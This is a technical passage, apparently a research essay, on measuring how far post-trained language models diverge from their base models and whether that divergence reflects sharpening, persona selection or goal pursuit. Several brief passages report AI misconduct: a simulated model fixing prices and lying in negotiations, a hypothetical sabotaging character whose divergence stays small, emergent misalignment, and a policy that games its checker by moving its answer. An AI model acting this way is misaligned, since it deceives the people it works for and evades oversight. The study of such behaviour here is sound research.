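| 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 490 million |
| 4,000 | 80 | 1 in 5.5 × 10³⁴ |

A prior of one in 3,000 is believable for a polite, well-informed assistant, but the last figure isn't believable for any character that someone could describe. Accepting it would mean treating the policy itself as a character and assigning it whatever tiny prior fits the measured divergence, which would "explain" any finite divergence. The test therefore works best with a separate estimate of q, such as the share of base-model responses that readers can't tell from the Assistant's. Because other characters may write similar text, that share probably overstates q and makes the ceiling too low.

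The bound applies to single responses as well as to the average. One response with a log-ratio of 30 nats rules out any q above e⁻³⁰, even if the average is small.

A prompt can also raise q, the Assistant's prior probability. Marks and colleagues mention early assistants that developers made by prompting a base model with 14 helpful conversations. If such a prompt raises q from one in a million to one in two, the ceiling on the divergence falls from 13.8 nats to 0.7. Any divergence above that needs another explanation.

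Divergence that keeps growing doesn't have to mean goal pursuit. Training may have changed the Assistant's habits throughout, so that no character in the base model writes quite as the policy does. *R²A* (2026) separates the choice of persona from the persona's behaviour in its formula for a model's behaviour, which multiplies the probability of selecting a persona by the probability of an action under that persona. If post-training changes only the selection probabilities, the ceiling holds, and spreading the choice over several characters adds at most the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities. If it also changes how a character writes, every token can add to the divergence.

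The Assistant may also not be a single character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes one view in which post-training assembles it from fragments of many speakers. An answer that moves from a doctor's habits to a programmer's may then require the model to select a new speaker at each change. Ten changes, each to a speaker with a 10% prior at that point, could add about 23 nats of divergence. The divergence would grow with the number of changes even if none of them improved the outcome.

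### Reward as evidence

The bound assumes that training selects a character, and there is a mathematical reason to think of some training this way. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from reinforcement learning without a penalty. Its best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several that tie. With a penalty of β times the KL divergence, the best policy is

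π*(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. For any policy, the average reward minus the penalty can be rewritten as

β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, improving the objective means moving closer to the posterior.

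Applied to the mixture of characters, this formula multiplies each character's weight by the average of exp(reward/β) over its responses, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose a helpful character has a weight of 10% and an average factor of 20, while all the others have a factor of 1. The helpful character's weight rises to 2/(2 + 0.9), or 69%. The update also shifts probability toward the higher-reward responses within each character, so the Bayesian reading doesn't imply that training only selects among characters.

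The Bayesian description also allows for strong selection. As β shrinks, the posterior concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. Conditioning on "this proof is correct" is Bayesian inference too, and it selects for correct proofs as strictly as a search would. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, but the reinforcement learning and Bayesian descriptions share the same optimum.

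*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the result as only suggestive of what happens in practice, and notes that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping early at a chosen divergence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward rose roughly with the square root of divergence in one set of experiments.

### Evidence from inside the models

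Experiments on models' internal activations give more direct support for persona selection. Marks and colleagues summarize work by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Adding one of these vectors to the activations produces the corresponding trait. Prompts and fine-tuning move the model along the same directions, as one would expect if fine-tuning acted partly like a prompt.

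Lu and colleagues found a related direction, the Assistant Axis, with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. The axis already exists in the pretrained models. Steering a chat model away from the Assistant's end can make it stop identifying as an AI, and emotional conversations can cause a similar drift. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about people and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant, although the stories offered no direct evidence about it.

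These findings show that training reuses representations of characters, but it may also do other things. Marks and colleagues think the strict view of fine-tuning as conditioning is probably too strong, citing small models that seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. They also describe an odd result with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's chat model. In a user's message, a coin flip decided whether the model would get a harmless task or a harmful one, but the message ended before giving the result. When asked to continue the user's text, the model chose the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The base model typically split evenly.

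Selecting a speaker for the Assistant's turns doesn't straightforwardly explain the shift, because the Assistant wasn't speaking there. If the base model gave each side 50% on that prompt, the choice between them accounts for only about 0.6 nats. But that small shift favours a particular outcome, unlike many larger stylistic changes.

### A character can have goals

The part of a divergence due to persona should not be classified as style. Predicting what an ambitious character does next requires some model of what that character wants, and a policy that plays the character may act on those wants. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize a business's profits, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. They ask whether such agency belongs to the Assistant character or to something outside it.

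The bound strengthens this objection. Suppose a base model assigns a prior probability of one in a thousand to a character who would sabotage a project while appearing to help. A policy that became this character would diverge from the base model by at most 6.9 nats on its own text, which averages less than 0.0001 nats per token over a 100,000-token task. The sabotage could be patient and skilful without pushing the divergence above 6.9 nats, because the base model could already predict how such a character behaves.

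Training may select such a character by accident. In experiments on emergent misalignment, models that learned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues attribute this to an inference about the speaker, since someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts included an explicit request for insecure code, training on the same code didn't make the model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled the effect and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

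A model can choose its character to achieve an outcome. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to keep users engaged. It learns to pick whichever character will hold a given user's attention, although none of the characters has that aim. If the base model is equally likely to use any of 20 characters, the choice adds at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, of divergence per conversation. All of that divergence could come from selecting for engagement, even if each character writes exactly as it would in the base model.

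## Sampling temperature and sharpened distributions

A base model can diverge a long way from itself without any training, because changing the sampling temperature changes its probabilities. If p is the model's distribution over the next token, sampling at temperature T draws from

p_T(token) ∝ p(token)^(1/T)

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, likely tokens gain probability and unlikely ones lose it, which is a form of sharpening. As T approaches 0, the model always picks its most likely token.

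Suppose the base model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the probabilities are squared to give 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The table compares several temperatures, with the last column assuming a response of 500 such tokens.

| Temperature | Token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | KL from T = 1, per token | KL over 500 tokens |
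|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.057 | 28.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.316 | 158 |
| Near 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 347 |

A divergence of 28.5 nats corresponds, under the best-of-n formula, to choosing the best of more than 6 trillion responses, although temperature sampling doesn't involve scoring or comparing responses. The divergence would be smaller for real text, because a base model is nearly certain of many tokens and temperature barely affects those. Temperature also has no effect on a choice between equally likely tokens.

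Sampling both models at the same high temperature has the opposite effect and hides divergence. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T before converting them to probabilities. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) proves that the next-token divergence between two models at temperature T is at most Δ²/(8T²), where Δ is the range, across tokens, of the difference between their logits. If Δ is 2, the limit is 0.5 nats at T = 1 and 0.125 nats at T = 2. Divergences measured at different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

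### Sharpening each token or the whole response

Temperature sharpens one token at a time. One can instead sharpen the distribution over whole responses, which gives the power distribution:

power(y|x) ∝ ref(y|x)^α

An α of 4 uses the same exponent as a temperature of 0.25, but the two methods can favour different responses. Suppose the base model starts a solution with either "Factor" or "Expand". After "Factor" it always continues the same way, and after "Expand" there are two equally likely continuations.

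| Response | Base model | Each token sharpened (T = 0.25) | Whole response sharpened (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Factor", only continuation | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| "Expand", first continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| "Expand", second continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |

Lowering the temperature favours "Expand" because it is the most likely first word, at 60%. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses favours "Factor" because it leads to the most likely response. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two resulting distributions differ in general, and say that people commonly mistake them for the same thing.

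The difference affects what a measurement can detect. Changing the temperature never reorders the tokens at a given position, so the base model's most likely token stays the most likely, but sharpening whole responses can reorder them, as it does here.

The same exponent can also move different prompts by very different amounts. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, show that when α is close to 1, the divergence is about

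½ · (α − 1)² · Var[ln ref(y|x)]

where Var is the variance across the base model's own responses. With α at 1.1, a prompt whose log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 nats diverges by about 0.125 nats, and one with a standard deviation of 20 diverges by about 2. A policy that diverges 16 times as far on one prompt as on another may have sharpened both by the same exponent.

### Fitting a temperature to the reference model

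To find out how much of a measured divergence a lower temperature could explain, fit one to the reference model:

1. Draw responses from the policy at temperature 1.
2. Run the reference model over these responses and keep its logits at every position.
3. For each of a range of temperatures, say from 0.2 to 5, divide the logits by the temperature, convert them to probabilities, and calculate the average log-probability of the policy's responses.
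4. Choose the temperature with the highest average.
5. Measure the policy's divergence from the reference model at that temperature.

Step 4 finds the temperature with the smallest divergence because

KL(π ‖ ref_T) = −H(π) − E[ln ref_T(y|x)]

and the policy's entropy, H(π), doesn't depend on T. The difference between the original divergence and the one in step 5 is the part that temperature accounts for. It can't be negative, since T = 1 is among the options.

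If the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy gives them 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, a temperature of 0.5 accounts for all of the divergence. If the policy instead swaps the probabilities of the first two tokens, giving 0.24, 0.66 and 0.11, its entropy is still 0.85 nats, but its divergence from the base model is 0.27 nats. The best-fitting temperature is then about 3.3, which flattens the base model's distribution instead of sharpening it and removes only 0.03 nats of the divergence. So low entropy doesn't establish that a policy is a sharpened version of its base model.

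A single temperature may not fit every position. Suppose that over 500 tokens of this kind, the policy matches the base model at T = 0.25 for half of them and at T = 1 for the rest. The total divergence is 79 nats. The best single temperature, about 0.48, accounts for 34 nats and leaves 45 that could be mistaken for something other than sharpening. Fitting a separate temperature to each half accounts for all 79.

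It therefore helps to repeat the fit separately for early and late positions, for positions where the base model is certain or uncertain, and for different kinds of prompt. The groups should be few and chosen in advance. A separate temperature at every position would make the fit too flexible, because when there are only two possible tokens, some temperature can reproduce any probabilities that keep the same token more likely.

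A quicker check is to count the positions where the policy's most likely token differs from the base model's, because no positive temperature can produce such a difference. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version they trained with GRPO, and found that the most likely token differed at about 4% of positions.

The part of the divergence due to temperature can overlap with the part due to style features. If a stock opening was already the base model's most common one, sharpening alone makes it more frequent. Subtracting both parts separately would then remove some of the same nats twice.

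### Base and aligned models

Post-trained models have much narrower distributions than base models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this in *LLM Probability Concentration* using the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy per token. A model with a branching factor of 12 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

They compared base and aligned models, mostly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. The aligned models' branching factors were typically two to five times lower. At the start of a response the gap could be tenfold, from 12 for the base model to 1.2 for the aligned one, a drop of 2.3 nats of entropy per token. They sampled with top-p at 0.9, so the full distributions would have higher branching factors.

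In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the supervised fine-tuning stage of post-training lowered the branching factor by 42.3%, and preference training with DPO lowered it by 20.5%. DPO had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter version, lowering the branching factor by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

The branching factor also often fell over the course of a response, including in base models. When the researchers replaced the start of the text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model. Some of the narrowing late in a response therefore comes from the model conditioning on its own text, so comparisons between models should use the same positions in the response.

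If post-training has already sharpened a model's output distribution, lowering the temperature should make less difference. The same team tested this on science and maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at T = 1, no truncation | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
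| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

The paper describes the aligned models' drops as typically under 10%, but the 8B Instruct model's drop was almost 20%. The aligned models were still less sensitive than the base models of the same size.

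The table also shows roughly how much of the benefit of post-training comes from sharpening. At T = 1, the 70B Instruct model beat its base model by 12.4 points. With the lower temperature and truncation, the gap was 0.5 points, well within the measurement error. For the smaller pair, the gap shrank only from 13.5 points to 9. On this test, changing the sampling settings gave the larger base model nearly everything that post-training had added, but the smaller one only about a third.

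A low branching factor could also come from the choice of opening. Yang, Li and Holtzman suggest that alignment steers a model towards tokens such as "Sure", after which the base model's own distribution is already narrow. To test this, they inserted single words from a small aligned model wherever a large base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor fell. If a policy changed only its openings, it would have a fitted temperature well below 1, or a different top token from the reference model, at the start and a temperature near 1 afterwards. If it sharpened everywhere, the temperature would be low throughout.

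Sharpening also affects calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% probability are right 70% of the time. At T = 0.5, a choice between answers with probabilities of 70% and 30% becomes 84% and 16%. The more likely answer is still right 70% of the time, so the model is overconfident. Doubling the temperature of the sharpened model would restore the original probabilities exactly. If post-training has changed which answer the model ranks first, raising the temperature can't restore the original probabilities, although it may still reduce overconfidence.

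### When likely answers tend to be right

Sharpening can affect outcomes a great deal, as the MMLU results show, so subtracting it from the divergence can remove part of what affects outcomes. If a base model's likely answers tend to be right, making them more likely raises its accuracy, even without any check that the answers are correct.

Karan and Du sampled from an approximation of the power distribution with α = 4, using only the base model. Their method repeatedly picks a random point in a partly written response, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version mainly by comparing the old and new versions' probabilities under the base model. They compared this method with using GRPO to train the model on maths problems. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

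| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model at T = 1 | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, low temperature alone gave about two-thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling gave 87% of it. On HumanEval, power sampling did better than GRPO. The sampler needed nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it needed no training or access to correct answers.

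Power sampling and reinforcement learning may also change a response in similar places. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a sparse set of positions where the base model is uncertain. So even if training changed only a few uncertain positions, that doesn't rule out sharpening.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, make the link with reinforcement learning exact. Suppose the standard objective, with its divergence penalty of β, uses the reward β(α − 1) · ln ref, which depends only on how likely the base model finds the response. The best policy, ref · exp(reward/β) before rescaling, is then proportional to

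ref · exp[(α − 1) · ln ref] = ref^α

which is the power distribution. Training with this reward would be selection, but for likelihood rather than correctness. Talwar and colleagues describe earlier work by Huang and colleagues that used a model's own log-probability as the reward. It improved accuracy over greedy decoding on a range of benchmarks.

Selecting for likelihood makes things worse when the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each can be written in only one way. With α = 4, the right answer's probability rises to 84% if it starts at 60%, but falls to 16% if it starts at 40%.

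Post-trained models show a similar split between problems. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on tasks that required several rounds of tool use. The base models were given a simple system prompt and a more lenient parser for their tool calls. With Google's Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, post-training raised the share of tasks solved in all 128 attempts from 0% to 26%, but also raised the share never solved from 12.4% to 44%. Sharpening would produce this pattern, but so would any training that made the model repeat one approach per task, even one the base model seldom used.

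### Replies to the power-sampling results

Talwar and colleagues question whether these gains come from the power distribution. They show that, with realistic amounts of computing, the samplers don't reach that distribution and mostly keep the likeliest candidates they find. A simpler method that generates several responses in parallel, and at intervals keeps and copies the likeliest ones, largely reproduced the gains. The team then trained models to match the power distribution more closely, but this improved on low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks, generally where the model was already fairly well suited to the task. These results undermine the original explanation for the gains, but the team still attributes the gains to picking responses that are likely under the base model.

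Whether sharpening helps also depends on how someone uses the responses. Yang, Sun and Ma compared ordinary sampling with power sampling when taking a majority vote over eight responses. Power sampling lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. It is especially likely to hurt a correct answer that the model can reach in several ways. If three correct solutions have a probability of 20% each and one wrong solution has 40%, the correct answer has a total probability of 60%. Sharpening with α = 4 reduces that to 16%.

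Zhang, Lu and colleagues give the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning adds something beyond sharpening. They used 120 problems from AIME, a competition whose problems are harder than most in MATH500, and sampled every model at T = 0.6, so the base model's distribution was already somewhat sharpened. GRPO raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. In their tests on the 2024 and 2025 problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling and did no better than greedy decoding.

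Some of that failure may be due to the sampler. The share of power-sampled responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so an exact sample from the power distribution might do better. But the team also ran a more direct comparison, in which they generated text with the base model and intervened only where its most likely token differed from the GRPO model's.

| Intervention | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
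|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start with "Alright", as the GRPO model does | 13.2% |
| Same start, then the base model's favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| GRPO model's favourite token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| GRPO model writes everything | 19.3% |

In the third row, the base model is fully sharpened at the positions where the two models' most likely tokens differ, so it always chooses its own most likely token there. This adds only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening. Using the GRPO model's most likely token at those positions adds another 3.7 points. A lower temperature could not have produced that second gain, because it would have made the base model more likely to choose its own top token.

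## Checking whether the divergence selects outcomes

Evidence that the divergence selects outcomes has to include a measurement of results. Researchers can compare the gain in score with the divergence, swap tokens between the two models, or change the style of a response while keeping its content. Zhang, Lu and colleagues swapped tokens to measure how much the changed choices affected the answer. Splitting the divergence into parts cannot measure that effect.

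### Outcome gained per nat

The cheapest check compares the divergence with the improvement that came with it:

1. State the score, and measure the policy's and the reference model's average scores on the same prompts.
2. Measure the total KL divergence on those prompts.
3. For each prompt, calculate the smallest divergence that could have produced the improvement, and average over the prompts.
4. Compare the measured divergence with this minimum.

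When responses simply pass or fail, the minimum divergence comes from the formula for a feature that is present or absent, with passing as the feature. The minimum should be calculated for each prompt and then averaged, because applying the formula to the average pass rate gives too small a value. Suppose both models always solve 30% of the problems and never solve another 40%, while the policy has gone from 1% to 100% on the rest. Average accuracy rises from about 30% to 60%, which gives a minimum of 0.19 nats. Averaging the minimums for each prompt gives 0.3 × 4.6, or about 1.4 nats. Using the average pass rate would therefore overstate the ratio of the policy's actual divergence to the minimum by a factor of about seven.

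Gao and colleagues made the best-known comparison of score with divergence in 2022, using GPT-3 models that are now old. The large "gold" reward model that stood in for people had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. "Proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The researchers optimized policies against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

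best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the policy starts to exploit the proxy's flaws. Each method has its own α and β. Under both methods the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n curve would peak at 6.25 nats and return to zero at 25. At 25 nats, the policy's gain per nat on the gold score would be zero, even though its responses had been selected very strictly using the proxy. So a poor result on this check is evidence only against selection for the stated score.

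Even with a perfect proxy, where β is zero, the gain grows only with the square root of the divergence, so quadrupling the divergence doubles the gain and halves the gain per nat. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a similar square-root limit for a softer version of best-of-n that favours high-scoring responses but doesn't always keep the top one. Comparing the gain per nat of two policies is therefore misleading unless their divergences are similar.

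Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues calculated the best-of-n divergences from a formula that Beirami and colleagues showed to be an upper bound, so the true gap between the methods is at least as wide as the calculated one.

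The proxy score was a better basis for comparison than KL. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold score, so a policy can evidently improve on one score at the same divergence without improving on another.

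### The same accuracy at different divergences

The training method also affects the size of the divergence. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The GRPO reward depended only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. Both methods could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but GRPO did so with a smaller divergence. The reference model was already instruction-tuned, so the figures aren't comparable with a divergence from a pretrained base model.

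A toy experiment in the same paper illustrates the reason. A small classifier labels handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose that for a 4, the reference model answers "4" 60% of the time, each of the other four even digits 5% of the time, and an odd digit 20% of the time. A policy that drops the odd answers and keeps the rest in proportion diverges from the reference by −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. A policy that always answers "0" diverges by −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats. Both policies are always correct, but the first gains 13 times as much accuracy per nat.

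Reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers, tends towards the first kind of policy, while supervised fine-tuning copies whichever correct answers are in its training data. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose this classifier's training labels to minimize the divergence, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning did, so the algorithm wasn't the cause. The R² between divergence and forgetting was 0.96 for the classifier and 0.71 for the language models.

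A large divergence for a small gain may therefore come from the training data, and it doesn't rule out strong selection. A divergence close to the minimum is more informative, because it means the policy has changed little apart from how often it passes. But a high gain per nat can come from a trivial change. The policy that learned to put its answer on the last line, where the checker reads it, doubled its score with a divergence of 0.69 nats, without solving any more problems.

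### Swapping tokens between the models

Token swaps test whether particular token choices cause the gain. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team had one model generate a response while both models predicted each next token. Wherever the JS divergence between the predictions exceeded a threshold, the other model supplied the token before the first model continued. The team could also cap the number of swaps and let the first model finish alone. The table gives average accuracy over 32 responses per problem on AIME 2024, with Qwen2.5-32B as the base model.

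| Tokens inserted | Tokens changed per response | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base text | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL text | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base text | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO text | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, swapping 13 SimpleRL tokens into each of the base model's responses raised its accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's 12.7%. Accuracy changed smoothly as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was decisive.

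The table counts only swaps where the two models would have written different tokens. In the first row, the SimpleRL model took over about 75 times per response, but only 38 of those swaps changed the text. For DAPO, the figures are 410 and 280.

Inserting any tokens from a better model might help. For DAPO on AIME 2024, the team also inserted tokens at random positions, and accuracy rose only slowly. But the two models agree at most positions, so a random swap usually changes very little. This control shows that the positions matter, but it is weaker evidence that the particular tokens do. The comparison by Zhang, Lu and colleagues is stricter because it uses the same rule for choosing positions and varies only the source of the token.

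The team doesn't report a matching control for base tokens in RL text. Those swaps may lower accuracy partly because the trained model has to continue from text it would not have written. Inserting equally unlikely tokens from a third model at the same positions would help separate that effect from the effect of the base tokens themselves. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) fixes the number of swaps before comparing rules for where to make them. This helps because a rule could otherwise appear better just by making more swaps.

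Changing a few tokens can have large indirect effects. In the AIME experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the swaps lengthened the average response from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the GRPO model's own. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, but it doesn't come from just inserting reflective words. The GRPO model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, but the fixed rules the researchers tried for inserting such words did not reproduce the benefit of the later swaps.

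The two models should also be the same size. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to choose about 8% of the tokens in text by a 0.6-billion-parameter base model. The combination outperformed the small model's own post-trained version. The larger model may have contributed abilities that post-training never gave the small one, so the result is little evidence about the small model's divergence from its base. Shen and colleagues describe the key tokens as planning decisions. Their classifier found planning words 7.5 times as often as usual among the 1% of tokens with the highest disagreement, but planning words still made up only 14% of those tokens.

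Swaps can also show how many nats of divergence the accuracy gain required. When the RL model supplies only occasional tokens, the mixture diverges from the base model only at those positions, so its total divergence is the sum of the KL there. If the RL model alone diverges by 40 nats and the mixture by 15, with equal accuracy, then the RL model's other 25 nats made no measurable difference to accuracy. None of these studies reports such a total.

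### Inserting words from a smaller model

Swaps have a similar effect on chat models. In *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model writes the answer, and a small aligned model supplies the next word whenever the base model's top token has a probability below 30% or 40%. The small model usually contributes about 10% of the tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman used the same kind of insertion to study the branching factor. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

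| Models | Large base | Small aligned | Combined | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Most of the inserted words were formatting or transitions, such as "Great", "1." and "Here", but such words can still change how the model approaches a problem. In one example, the Llama base model immediately gives a wrong answer, but after the inserted words "So, let's" it works through the problem and gets it right. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words joined together, the large Gemma base model solved 6.7% of the problems and the small aligned model 4.7%, but together they solved 86%. Since the small model could hardly do the task, it must mostly have led the large one to use an ability it already had.

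Part of this gain comes from getting the base model to answer in a usable form. A strong 27-billion-parameter model that scores 12.4 when given a bare instruction is probably more capable than that score suggests. When Fei and colleagues gave the base models the three fixed examples from URIAL instead, Gemma's average rose to 59.8, a gain about four-fifths as large as the one from inserted words. Llama 2's average rose to 47.6, a little over half of its gain from inserted words. OLMo's fell to 16.2, partly because the prompt made it refuse harmless questions. The study has no control that inserts neutral words at the same positions, so we can't tell from it how much the choice of words mattered.

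### Exchanging style and content

Token swaps change style and substance together. To separate them, one can rewrite finished responses:

1. Take a response from the policy and one from the reference model to the same prompt.
2. Have another model rewrite each response in the other's style, keeping its claims, steps and answer.
3. Rewrite the results back into their original styles.
4. Grade the rewritten versions by the stated score, without telling the graders where each one came from.

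Step 3 is needed because rewriting introduces changes of its own, such as smoother prose or lost detail. *RATE* (2024), a method for finding which features reward models score more highly, therefore compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so if it introduces similar changes each time, those changes cancel out in the comparison.

Suppose the score is the share of readers who manage to fix their computer, and the test gives these results:

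| | Reference model's style | Policy's style |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's content | 40% | 46% |
| Policy's content | 58% | 70% |

The policy improves on the reference by 30 points. Its style accounts for 6 or 12 of them, depending on which content it is paired with, and its content accounts for the remaining 24 or 18. In the 12-nat example, lists and a stock opening made up 9.6 nats, four-fifths of the divergence. If they were also the only style differences here, they would account for between a fifth and two-fifths of the improvement.

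Zhang, Xiong and colleagues ran half of this test when they stripped formatting from responses, but they measured a judge's preference rather than whether the answer worked for anyone.

The rewriting is the weak point, because it can change content. In one *RATE* example, a mostly favourable film review complains of a jumble of subplots. After the review was rewritten as negative and then as positive again, the jumble had become a "rich tapestry" and the closing recommendation was gone. Removing a feature also seems to be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model judge rated direct rewrites 9.4 out of 10 when they added a feature and 8.0 when they removed one. A more careful method scored above 9 for both, but the judge was still a language model, so it makes sense to have people check a sample for changed facts.

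### Interchangeable tokens that change the result

In *Sparse but Critical*, swapping in about 29 of the base model's tokens per response was enough to wipe out everything that SimpleRL training had added. The base model's tokens mostly made sense in context, and a reader would often have called them equivalent to the tokens they replaced.

This is a problem for the argument that post-training is superficial because the shifted tokens are mostly stylistic. Lin and colleagues may well be right about which words shift, but those words may still affect the result. Starting with "Alright", which looks as empty as "Certainly!", gave the base model about a third of GRPO's gain on AIME.

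Rewriting a finished response can't detect whether a word affected the outcome by changing what the model wrote next. Deleting "Alright" from a completed solution doesn't change whether the answer is correct, so if the score is correctness, the word is a style feature of the finished text. But while the model is writing, the word changes what comes next, which can still affect the score. Testing for this effect requires changing the word before the model writes the rest.

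A reader who calls two tokens interchangeable is nearly right about any single token. If the 38 SimpleRL tokens contributed equally, each added less than half a percentage point to the score. To detect an effect that small by letting the model continue from each of two tokens, you would need about 80,000 continuations per token at a pass rate of 20%, for a standard error of 0.2 points. Labelling or testing tokens one at a time will miss such effects. Swapping a whole group, such as every discourse marker at a high-divergence position, could reveal them and would directly test whether stylistic words as a class affect the score.

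Fei and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from their own swaps, that alignment and core abilities are largely separable. A larger aligned model made little difference, while a larger base model helped a lot. Both readings can be true if pretraining supplies most of the ability and post-training affects whether the model uses it.

### From better maths to a goal

The swaps are good evidence that the divergence selects outcomes when the score is correctness on competition problems. Training rewarded correct answers, the policy's choices shifted, and undoing a small share of those changes removed the gain in correctness. This result would be very unlikely if only the style had changed.

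They are much weaker evidence that the policy has a goal, meaning a result it would pursue by different means in different situations. Suppose one policy checks its work out of habit and another checks because it is trying to be right. On AIME, both write "let me check" in the same places, and swapping those tokens out would hurt both equally. The policies would behave differently when checking is a bad idea, such as when the response is near its length limit and has room only for the answer. The second policy would stop checking if it knew about the limit.

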